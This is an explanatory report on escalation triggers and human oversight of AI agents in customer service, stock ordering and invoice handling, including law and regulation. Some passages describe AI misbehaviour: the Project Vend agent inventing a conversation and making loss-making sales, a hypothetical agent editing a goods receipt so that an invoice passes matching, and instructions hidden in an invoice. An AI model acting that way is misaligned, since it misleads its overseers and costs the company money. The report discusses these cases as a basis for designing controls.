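The detector is equally good in both columns. Precision is lower in the live service only because 5% of customers there need a person, compared with half in the test. A company that sees a precision of 92% in a supplier's brochure should ask what share of the test cases needed a handoff. For vulnerable bank customers, 76 needless phone calls may be acceptable if the detector misses only four people who need help.

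Handoff results also depend on the test cases. Atreya and colleagues measured handoffs with a set of trigger phrases. "I have dementia" is easier to recognise as a reason for handoff than "my husband always dealt with the bank", but remarks of the second kind may be more common in practice.

They also compared a language model's yes-or-no ratings of conversations with those of human experts. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. If the company relies on a model to detect distress, staff should therefore check a sample of the model's judgements.

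### Why containment is a poor target

Companies often judge an AI service agent by containment, the share of chats that never reach human staff. Containment is an easily measured proxy for the work the agent saves, but it counts missed escalations and customers who give up as successes. A manager can also raise it by hiding the button for reaching a person.

Judging the Taobao chats by containment, the share handled without human staff, would have ranked the outcomes almost backwards. All the technical escalations would count as failures even though their quality held up, while all the unescalated chats would count as successes even though their ratings were 0.858 points lower.

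The containment rate, which is the share of chats that end without a handoff to staff, can overstate how many problems an agent solves. Counting repeat contacts corrects part of this error. Suppose one agent contains 70% of chats and 30% of those customers come back about the same problem within a week, while another contains 60% and only 10% come back. The first has settled 49% of all chats and the second 54%, so the agent with lower containment has saved more work. The count has to include customers who come back by phone or email, or the company will treat their problems as solved when they have only switched channels.

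The right comparison is with human staff and not with zero. On Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people handled the great majority of those chats. Repeat contact also misses customers who have given up on the company altogether, and on Taobao it gave no hint of the low ratings in the unescalated chats. A company needs several measures together:

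- repeat contact within seven days, for the agent's chats and for similar chats that people handled
- ratings for the same two groups, with the share of customers who gave one
- the share of customers who asked for a person and got one, and how long they waited
- the share who left before the agent or a person had solved the problem
- missed escalations, from an audit of chats that the agent kept.

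Escalated chats can also reduce later escalations by showing staff what to fix. At the financial platform, staff who take over a chat see the help articles and rules the agent had to choose from, and mark what went wrong. If the right article was there but ranked too low, the correction goes to the ranking model. If no article covered the question, someone can write one.

### The right to reach a person

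Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) bans companies from using answering machines and similar tools as their only form of customer service. It also requires chatbots to let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation, including the start. A system that makes customers ask twice before transferring them would probably conflict with this requirement.

The staff member must reply in real time, and a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor. The company may not disconnect anyone because the wait is long. If a consumer discloses a vulnerability, the law presumes that it exists, so the agent should not ask for proof.

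The law covers basic services such as energy, water, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, although telecoms and finance follow their own sector's rules first. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers, if they or their group had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. It protects only consumers, so it would not cover a café buying cups for its business.

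KPMG (2026) dates the law's entry into force to 28 December 2025, with twelve months for companies to adapt. Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, likewise gives 28 December 2026 as the end of that period. (The law's own preamble mentions six months.)

The waiting time limit is the most demanding requirement. Companies must ensure that 95% of requests for a person get an answer "on average" in under three minutes, which is ambiguous. If 95% of customers must wait less than three minutes, one employee who can handle ten cases an hour could accept fewer than one request an hour under the simple queue model. If only the average wait must be under three minutes, the same employee could accept about three requests an hour.

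Answering quickly is much easier for large teams. Ten such employees sharing a queue could accept about 70 requests an hour and still answer 95% of them within three minutes.

The law also sets deadlines for the answer, since reaching a person doesn't settle the case. The general limit is 15 working days, with five days for billing disputes and two hours for questions about an interruption to a basic service. A company can't close a case just because it has missed the deadline. It must also prove that it complied, so it needs a record of when each customer asked for a person and when one replied. Outside finance, it can't send a satisfaction survey until it has resolved the case, so it can't ask for a rating at the end of a chat if the customer is still waiting for a decision.

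EU law already includes a narrower right for consumers buying financial services at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, whose rules apply from June 2026, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, on which it consulted in 2025, could extend such a right to other sectors.

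The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill from July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States.

### Who answers for wrong advice

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

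Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told the customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

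The ruling means that a company can't treat an agent's answers as harmless just because the agent can't make payments. If the café's supplier wrongly tells the owner that it will pay for cups from another shop, the owner may buy them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts or make every mistaken promise enforceable. Moffatt had relied on the advice and lost money as a result.

An unclear policy is therefore a reason to escalate when the customer is about to spend money based on the answer. Moffatt's question also mentioned a death in the family, so a vulnerability trigger could have brought in a staff member before the chatbot gave any advice about fares.

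## Exceptions in forecasting, ordering and stock

Customers often complain when a refund goes wrong, but an order for too many boxes may go unnoticed until the warehouse runs out of room. Escalation triggers for replenishment, the routine reordering of stock, therefore rely mostly on numbers.

### From forecast to purchase order

Suppose the café's supplier sells an average of 1,000 boxes of lids a week, with a standard deviation of 150. Every Monday its agent orders more from a manufacturer that takes a week to deliver. The agent goes through five steps:

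1. Forecast: it predicts sales of 1,000 boxes a week. Today's order arrives next Monday and has to last until the Monday after, so the stock must cover two weeks. That takes 2,000 boxes plus a reserve of 350 for busy weeks, which makes a target of 2,350.
2. Stock check: it finds 350 boxes on the shelf and 1,000 due today from last week's order.
3. Order quantity: it subtracts those 1,350 boxes from the target and proposes an order for 1,000.
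4. Supplier: it checks that the manufacturer can deliver that many on time and at the agreed price.
5. Release: if no trigger fires, it sends the purchase order, which commits the company to pay.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind, with a cap on each order. The reserve depends on the profit from selling a box, divided by the sum of that profit and the cost of holding an unsold box for a week. If the profit is $1.90 and the holding cost is $0.10, the ratio is 95%, so the stock should cover demand 95% of the time. If demand is normally distributed, that requires a reserve of 1.645 standard deviations of two weeks' demand, or about 350 boxes.

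Each step has its own exceptions. The thresholds in the table are examples, and a company would set its own.

| Step | Exception | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Demand spike | Last week's sales were above 1,450 |
| Forecast | New product code | Fewer than 12 weeks of sales history |
| Stock check | Missing or late data | No stock update for 24 hours, or a count below zero |
| Order quantity | Unusual order | Below 550 or above 1,450 boxes |
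| Order quantity | Stock building up | Stock and open orders exceed four weeks of sales |
| Supplier | Late or short delivery | Two days late, or less than 90% of the order confirmed |
| Release | Order beyond the agent's authority | Value above the agent's limit for one order or one day |

An order-size trigger can miss a supplier failure until it has done damage. If today's 1,000 boxes never arrive, only 350 are left to sell this week. Next Monday the shelf is empty, but the system still counts the lost boxes as on their way, along with the 1,000 it has just ordered, so it orders 350 when it should order far more. The lower limit of 550 would catch that order, but a late-delivery trigger would already have fired on Wednesday.

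### An order for 1,600 boxes

One Monday the agent proposes an order for 1,600 boxes. A three-standard-deviation trigger escalates any order more than 450 boxes above or below the mean. This order is 600 boxes, or four standard deviations, above the mean, so it goes to a person.

The reviewer can't tell the cause from the size of the order alone. If the agent has raised its weekly forecast from 1,000 boxes to 1,300, the two-week target rises by 600, so a 30% increase in the forecast raises the order by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. The order is also 1,600 if someone has deleted a record of 600 boxes from the stock count. The reviewer needs to see the forecast, the stock count and the open deliveries to tell these cases apart.

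With a steady forecast, each order replaces the previous week's sales, so orders should vary about as much as demand. If demand follows a normal distribution, an order falls outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. Across 5,000 products with weekly orders, that means 13 or 14 escalations a week by chance alone, split about evenly between large and small orders. At six minutes each, they take a reviewer under an hour and a half. A trigger at two standard deviations would fire about 228 times a week, which is nearly 23 hours of work. An order four standard deviations above the mean would occur by chance only about once every six weeks across the catalogue.

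Real demand often has more extreme weeks than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose a product sells one box a week on average, and customers buy independently of one another. The standard deviation of weekly sales is also one, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the mean is four boxes. Sales will exceed four boxes in about 0.37% of weeks, nearly three times as often as the normal distribution predicts. A company should therefore test a new trigger on a year of past orders before turning it on.

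The period also has to match the ordering interval. If the supplier starts ordering every two weeks, the average order becomes 2,000 boxes with a standard deviation of about 212, and an order of 1,600 is not unusual.

The trigger also misses smaller errors that repeat. If the agent orders 1,400 boxes every week while sales stay at 1,000, each order passes, but the stock grows by 400 boxes a week. The weeks-of-stock trigger would catch this and might have stopped the drinks maker's surplus.

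### Why promotions need their own rule

If a promotion raises sales of lids to 1,600 boxes a week, an order for 1,600 is correct, but the ordinary trigger escalates it needlessly. With 200 products on promotion, it could produce 200 needless escalations at once. Worse, if the agent overlooks the promotion and orders 1,000, the order looks normal, so the trigger doesn't escalate it and the shelf empties.

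The system should compare the order with past promotions instead. If those sold 1,600 boxes a week on average, with a standard deviation of 180, the limits become 1,060 and 2,140. An order for 1,600 passes, and an order that doesn't account for the promotion goes to a person. This requires a promotion calendar that the system can read and a trigger for promotions that have no past equivalent.

The ordinary average also has to exclude promotional weeks. If one week in ten is promotional and the system includes those weeks, the upper limit rises from 1,450 to about 1,770, and a mistaken order for 1,600 in an ordinary week would pass.

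### When buyers overrule the system

Escalating an order helps only if a person improves on the system's decision. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test of this at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling products from stores, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others.

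The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for new products but lowered it for mature and declining ones, which made up most of the range. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers did better on new parts because they could ask manufacturers which ones were selling. The software had no sales history for these parts, but the manufacturers knew because car dealers buy new parts early for warranty repairs.

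A later experiment at a spare parts chain had a better overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), 24 buyers could change the demand forecast, while an algorithm still calculated the stock. This raised profit by 4.92% across 17,476 products compared with full automation. Changing the forecast may be safer than overruling the final decision, because the algorithm still does the arithmetic. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, so they don't prove this.

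The gains were uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross profit. The top fifth accounted for about 97% of the benefit from the buyers' changes. Among products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the changes reduced profit. By these figures, letting buyers review only the top 30% would have earned slightly more than letting them review everything. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the 30% cutoff, because the cutoff was chosen using the same results. Still, the buyers had changed the forecasts of low earners nearly as often as those of high earners, so they weren't concentrating on the products where they helped most.

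### Raising and lowering forecasts

Most of the evidence measures forecast accuracy instead of profit. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software produced forecasts that staff could change. The changes improved accuracy on average at the first three companies.

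An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), breaks down the results. These are the figures for those three companies:

| Change to the forecast | Average error before | Average error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

Raising a forecast did reduce the median error slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of large overestimates caused most of the harm. Staff were probably too optimistic, for example about how much a promotion would sell. Larger changes were also more reliable. When staff raised a forecast by more than the median of about 20%, they had the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller rises.

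Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people make large changes to forecasts only when they have a good reason, while many small changes merely show that someone is doing their job. They report an average gain of 3.6 percentage points from all the changes and say it would have been over 20 if staff had only been allowed to lower forecasts. The second figure appears to average only the forecasts that staff lowered. Across all the changed forecasts, the figures in their table imply a gain of about nine points, still more than double the 3.6 reported.

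When the retailer's staff raised forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%, but they had been estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not the most likely sales. A company should make sure that its agent and its reviewers use the same definition of "forecast". Otherwise, a reviewer may add a reserve that the formula already includes.

Newer studies are less favourable to human judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Staff changes to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, and there was little evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that planners did not improve accuracy on average across 30 million forecasts for a European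 grocery chain.

This suggests that the supplier should send products that are new or high-earning to a buyer, and leave most small deviations on established, low-earning products to the system. The buyer should have to give a reason for raising a forecast, such as a confirmed order from a hospital, and the system could reject changes under 10%. But staff in these studies mostly chose which forecasts to change, so they may do better or worse on cases that a trigger selects for them.

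### People and AI agents together

Baek and colleagues tested AI agents more directly on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some with real sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent did better when it saw the formula's recommendation than when it worked alone, and both did better than the formula. The agent's advantage was largest when deliveries were unreliable and a quarter of orders never arrived, because it could work out that an order was lost. The formula did better when demand was stable, because the agent sometimes mistook random variation for a real change.

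The agent was also poor at adjusting to costs. Working alone, it barely stocked more when running out became far more expensive. When the profit from a sale rose from 1 to 19 times the holding cost, it ended with leftover stock in 76% of periods, up from 74%. When delivery times were fixed, it worked best to have the agent forecast demand and the formula calculate the order.

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people play three ordering games in a classroom. The table shows average profit as a share of what the company would earn if it met all demand and never had leftover stock.

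| Who decides the order | Share of ideal profit |
|---|---|
| The formula | 38% |
| A person, with the formula's advice | 47% |
| The agent, with the formula's advice | 48% |
| The agent, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 46% |
| A person, with advice from both | 53% |

People helped most by spotting lost orders, sudden changes in demand and seasonal patterns that the agent had missed. Occasional guidance did not help, which is discouraging for a company that wants one manager to supervise many agents. But the players handled one product at a time and could consider every order, whereas the supplier has 5,000 products. The experiment also didn't test a system that sends people only the exceptions.

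In longer simulations, AI agents can still do worse than simple rules. *AutoVend* (2026) had five agents manage 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with shared stock and purchasing delays. Four of the five did worse than a rule-based stock control system.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real shop, which consisted of a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

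In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who argued. It did reorder products when they ran low. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, were to stock about 30 of each product and not order "excessively" more. Ordinary code can't enforce "excessively", and a limit on order size wouldn't have stopped sales below cost, though a check that compared each price with the purchase cost would have.

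Claudius also contacted people for the wrong reasons. It invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent employee at Andon Labs, then claimed that it would deliver products in person. When staff pointed out that this was impossible, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The emails were a kind of escalation, but they came from the agent's confusion about what it was. Meanwhile, it made the loss-making sales without anyone's approval.

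For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and Claudius could now see what each item had cost. It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It had no access to a payment system, so it needed a person for every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Several things changed at once, so it's hard to know how much each contributed, but Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective.

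Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a company that has one agent approve another's orders should not count this as independent review.

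The approval rule for purchases also left a gap. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The executive agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and neither agent flagged a problem. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. No money had moved, so a rule covering only payments wouldn't have caught it. The supplier's agent could similarly promise a manufacturer a year's orders by email. Any new kind of contract should therefore go to a person, even if it involves no immediate payment.

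These models are well behind those of late 2026, and employees were trying to trick the agents running the shop. The missing checks are more relevant now than the agents' particular mistakes.

### Who should own the thresholds

Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, an article in *Inside Supply Management*, argues that the managers who run the operation should set these thresholds. Software suppliers want settings that suit many customers, and IT departments care most about security and keeping systems running. Neither knows what a needless stop costs on a particular production line, or what a missed one could cause. Panigrahi, an executive at an industrial software company, compares a threshold to a manufacturing tolerance, which the people responsible for the process would normally set.

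Under his proposal, the agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation on moderate ones, and escalates risky or unfamiliar ones. Managers would track the escalation rate, how long cases take to resolve, and whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain need correction. If the escalation rate stays flat as volume grows, he takes it as a warning that the agent isn't learning to distinguish routine cases. A flat rate could also mean the mix of cases hasn't changed, so a manager should audit some cases before changing the threshold.

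Panigrahi is right that operations managers know the most about costs, but they don't always bear all of them. Suppose an excess order costs the supplier $60, of which $45 comes out of the warehouse's budget. If a review costs $6, the right confidence threshold is 90%. A purchasing manager who counts only the other $15 would set it at 60%, and might not realise that this is too low.

There is some evidence that such pressures affect stock decisions. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of a car parts retailer that supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Its managers could override software that recommended which parts to stock. According to the managers, independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers removed products in 7% of their overrides for the company's own stores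 and in 37% of those for independent stores. The pressure made their decisions worse, because they often removed parts that would probably have sold. The study also found that managers added value on new products and on those with volatile demand, so taking away their discretion would lose that benefit.

Managers may also overreact to an agent's mistakes. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers reacted more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in traditional forecasts that performed equally well. After one embarrassing order, an operations manager might tighten every escalation trigger and fill the human review queue for months.

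It is probably best to divide the authority. Operations managers would estimate the costs and choose the everyday thresholds, and could tighten them immediately, with an expiry date on the change. Loosening a threshold or raising a hard limit would need approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales or speed. IT staff would make and record the changes but wouldn't choose the numbers. The system would have to enforce the approvals, since Citigroup's traders changed an order limit hundreds of times without the required permission. Whoever audits the orders that the agent handled alone should not report to the manager who set the thresholds.

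## Exceptions in finance and between departments

When the manufacturer delivers cups to the café's supplier, it also sends an invoice, and the supplier's finance department must decide whether to pay. Ordinary software makes most of these decisions by comparing documents. Staff or an AI agent handle the invoices that fail the comparison.

### Matching an invoice

Accountants call the comparison three-way matching because it uses three documents. The purchase order records what the supplier agreed to buy and at what price, the goods receipt records what its warehouse counted, and the invoice is the manufacturer's bill. The software works through them in order:

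1. It looks up the purchase order by the number on the invoice. If no such order exists, the invoice is an exception.
2. It checks that nobody has already entered the same invoice.
3. It compares the quantity on the invoice with the quantity the warehouse received.
4. It compares the price on the invoice with the price on the order.
5. It works out the difference in dollars. If the difference is within a set tolerance, the software schedules the payment. If not, the invoice is an exception.

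Suppose the supplier orders 75 boxes at $40 each, for a total of $3,000, and its tolerance is 2% or $50, whichever is lower. On this order 2% is $60, so the $50 limit applies.

| Boxes received | Boxes billed | Price billed | Overcharge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | $40.00 | None | Pay |
| 75 | 75 | $40.60 | $45 | Pay |
| 75 | 75 | $41.00 | $75 | Exception |
| 70 | 75 | $40.00 | $200 | Exception |

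A tolerance of "2% or $50" is ambiguous unless the policy specifies whether the higher or lower limit applies. If the software uses the higher one, it will pass a $100 invoice that is $50 too high and a $100,000 invoice that is $2,000 too high.

The tolerance exists because resolving a difference costs money. Someone has to write to the manufacturer, wait for an answer and perhaps pay late. A $50 tolerance makes sense if this costs about $50. If an agent can settle most differences for $5, the tolerance should be lower.

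The second row of the table shows the weakness of the method. A manufacturer that adds 1.5% to every $3,000 invoice collects an extra $45 per invoice without ever triggering an exception. At 200 invoices a year, the supplier overpays by $9,000. The manufacturer can find the tolerance by raising its bills until somebody complains. It might also find it by asking the agent that answers its emails.

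A running total would catch this. If the supplier allows each manufacturer $200 of unexplained overcharges per quarter, the fifth invoice brings the total to $225 and goes to a person. It also helps to check who benefits from the errors, since honest mistakes should sometimes favour the buyer. If they favoured each side equally often, ten in a row would favour the manufacturer about once in 1,000 times. Such a run still doesn't prove fraud, because a supplier that checks 500 honest manufacturers has a nearly 40% chance of finding at least one by luck, and an outdated price in the supplier's own order system would produce one every time.

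For price differences there is an even simpler remedy, which is to pay the agreed $3,000 and tell the manufacturer why.

An AI agent is more useful for handling exceptions than for the comparison itself, which doesn't need one. For instance, it can work out that "12 oz ripple cup, white" on the invoice is the "350 ml paper cup" on the order, or ask the warehouse for a missing receipt. But it shouldn't be able to edit the documents being compared. An agent told to clear exceptions could clear the one in the last row of the table by changing the goods receipt from 70 boxes to 75. All three documents would then match, and the buyer would pay for five boxes it never received.

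### Approval, separation and reconciliation

Companies had controls against error and theft in accounts departments long before AI agents, and most of them work for agents too. The first is to set tiers of approval by amount. The supplier might use these:

| Value of the purchase | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | The agent |
| Over $1,000, up to $10,000 | The purchasing manager |
| Over $10,000, up to $100,000 | The finance director |
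| Over $100,000 | Two directors |

Companies normally approve the purchase order, so an invoice that matches an approved order doesn't need a second approval. An invoice without an order is riskier because nobody has agreed to the purchase, so it should go through the approval tiers for its full amount. If an invoice doesn't match its order, the supplier can apply the tiers to the difference alone. Otherwise a $75 discrepancy on a $90,000 invoice would need the finance director's approval. As with refunds, the software also has to add up related purchases so that an agent can't split an order to stay within its tier.

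Separation of duties means that nobody controls a payment from start to finish. The table shows what can go wrong when one agent has two permissions that should be separate.

| The agent can | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Add a new manufacturer and pay it | The supplier pays a company that doesn't exist |
| Place an order and confirm its delivery | The supplier pays for goods that never arrived |
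| Change bank details and release payments | The payment for a genuine invoice goes to a thief |

Separating duties is useful even though an agent has no motive to steal, because anyone who tricks the agent, for example with instructions hidden in an invoice, can use every permission it has. A mistake is also more likely to get through when the agent that made it checks the work.

Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they fail on different invoices. If each independently misses 10% of bad invoices, 1% get past both, but if they run on the same model and misread the same invoices, as many as 10% can. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent that approved the shopkeeper's requests had this problem. The agents also need separate logins, because two agents that share an administrator's account can each perform every step.

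Changes to bank details need a separate check because matching doesn't catch fraudulent ones. If a thief tricks someone into changing the account number on file, the next invoice will still match its order and receipt. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes a similar scheme at brokerage firms, where criminals use a hacked or imitated email address to request a transfer from a customer's account to a third party. The effective practices it lists include verifying email addresses and signatures and reviewing transfers to third parties the customer hasn't used before. It also warns of fake audio and video made with AI, so a familiar voice on a call is weak evidence that a request is genuine.

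A sensible procedure for the supplier is to call the manufacturer on the number already on file, never on one in the message. A second person then enters the new account, and the system holds the first payment for a few days. An agent can prepare the change and block payments in the meantime, but it shouldn't be able to complete the change alone.

The last control is month-end reconciliation, when the supplier compares its ledger with the manufacturer's statement. Suppose the ledger shows a debt of $5,800 and the statement shows $6,000. The $200 difference may be a credit the manufacturer still owes for the five boxes that never came. An agent could make the figures agree by entering a $200 "adjustment", which would hide the problem. Adjustments should therefore need a documented reason and a person's approval.

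Reconciliation would also reveal a payment to a thief, because the manufacturer's statement would still list the invoice as unpaid, but by then the money could have been gone for a month. An agent makes it easy to run the comparison every night, which shortens the delay if the manufacturer can share its records daily. Nightly reconciliation would still miss the 1.5% overcharge, because both sets of books contain the inflated price.

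### What companies automate now

Reporting from 2026 offers more opinion than measurement on agents' progress in this work. FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI at brokerage firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them, which is the reading part of exception handling. Ruppert describes agents at these firms as moving from discussion into early practical use in six kinds of work. Two of these, process automation and fraud detection with faster escalation, are close to the back office.

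Trade writers tend to blame poor data for agents' difficulties with exceptions. Wong (2026) argues in *Can AI beat exceptions out of the back office?* that agents can help operations teams with exceptions, but that the teams need to get their data in order first. John Landy, technology chief at the payments software company Billtrust, makes the same case in PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026). He questions the value of a mass of records to an agent that can't tell whether a customer is disputing an invoice or just prefers to pay another way.

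Billtrust sells software for this problem, so Landy's assertion that most agent projects hit it first is a vendor's claim. The figure of 100 problems a day is calculated as 1% of 10,000 decisions and doesn't measure how often agents fail. Still, the underlying point is good. A better model won't help if the supplier's order system contains last year's prices, because every correct invoice will become an exception.

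### Why most fraud alerts are false

Banks and large accounts departments also score payments for signs of fraud, such as a new recipient or an odd hour. Even a detector that seems accurate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. If its detector flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate payments, it produces 90 real alerts and 999 false ones a day.

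| Fraud rate | Legitimate payments flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching more frauds hardly changes this. If the detector in the first row caught 99% of them, the share of its alerts that are real frauds would rise only to 9%. Flagging fewer legitimate payments has a far bigger effect, as the last row shows.

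Alerts can be worth reviewing even when most of them are false. At $8 per alert, the bank in the first row spends about $97 for each fraud it finds, which saves money if the average fraud costs $500. In the second row it spends almost $900 per fraud, so the review loses money.

The scores may be far too high. Because fraud is rare, developers often train detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. Unless someone corrects for this, the scores are calculated as though half of all payments were fraudulent. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a payment with an uncorrected score of 99% has only about a 9% chance of being fraudulent.

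When the bank has more alerts than its staff can handle, it has to rank them. Ranking them by the chance of fraud alone leaves out how much money is at stake and how long each investigation takes.

| Alert | Chance of fraud | Amount | Expected loss | Time to investigate | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $50 | $30 | 5 minutes | $6.00 |
| B | 5% | $8,000 | $400 | 20 minutes | $20.00 |
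| C | 20% | $900 | $180 | 10 minutes | $18.00 |
| D | 2% | $40,000 | $800 | 2 hours | $6.67 |

An investigator with 30 minutes who starts with the likeliest frauds will finish A and C and prevent an expected loss of $210. One who starts with the largest expected loss will open D and run out of time before finishing it. Ranking by expected loss prevented per minute selects B and C, which prevents $580. These figures assume that an investigation stops the whole loss, which is true only while the bank still holds the money. A payment due to leave in five minutes should therefore move up the list. The earlier discussion of staff who review suspicious applications covers how to assign alerts to investigators.

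An AI agent can review alerts first and close the obvious false ones. If it closes 80% of the 999 false alerts but also 5% of the 90 real ones, staff get about 285 alerts, of which 30% are real. The bank saves around $6,400 a day in reviews and loses about $2,250 to the four or five frauds that the agent wrongly closed. That assumes an average fraud of $500. If one of the closed alerts was a $40,000 transfer, the bank loses far more than it saves that day, so people should review the alerts on large payments.

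Money laundering alerts need a different ranking, because the bank may lose nothing when it misses one. The law still requires it to look.

### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and it has no rulebook for AI agents. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. Rule 3310 requires a written anti-money-laundering programme, approved in writing by senior management. Duties on record keeping, communications and fair dealing also still apply when an agent does the work.

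Everything specific to agents in the 2026 oversight report is a suggestion. FINRA invites firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when. The report creates no new legal requirements, and Ruppert's note on agents has a similar disclaimer.

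Secondhand accounts can make FINRA's suggestions look like requirements. FINRA says that if a firm relies on generative AI for supervision, its policies "may consider" the model's reliability and accuracy. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, describes this as something firms "should ensure". The stricter version is probably still good advice. If a firm's agent sent money to the wrong account, the firm would have to defend its supervisory system as reasonable, which would be hard without a record of the agent's actions.

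FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of FINRA's member firms now use generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions for agents have become more concrete. They include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

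That last suggestion is stricter than most of the designs described so far. FINRA doesn't oversee the café's supplier, but if the supplier adopted the same rule, its agents could match invoices and propose refunds while a separate system or a person sent the money. This restriction seems reasonable for a broker holding customers' savings, but it is probably excessive for $20 refunds, provided the payment system enforces the limits.

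### EU rules on automated credit decisions

The EU directly regulates one kind of automated financial decision, credit decisions about people. Three laws set binding requirements for these decisions, though one of the laws has been postponed.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main effect on credit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies; changes still under negotiation | Restricts significant decisions made solely by software |
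| Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 | Gives borrowers a right to human intervention |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 | Requires human oversight of credit assessment systems |

The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

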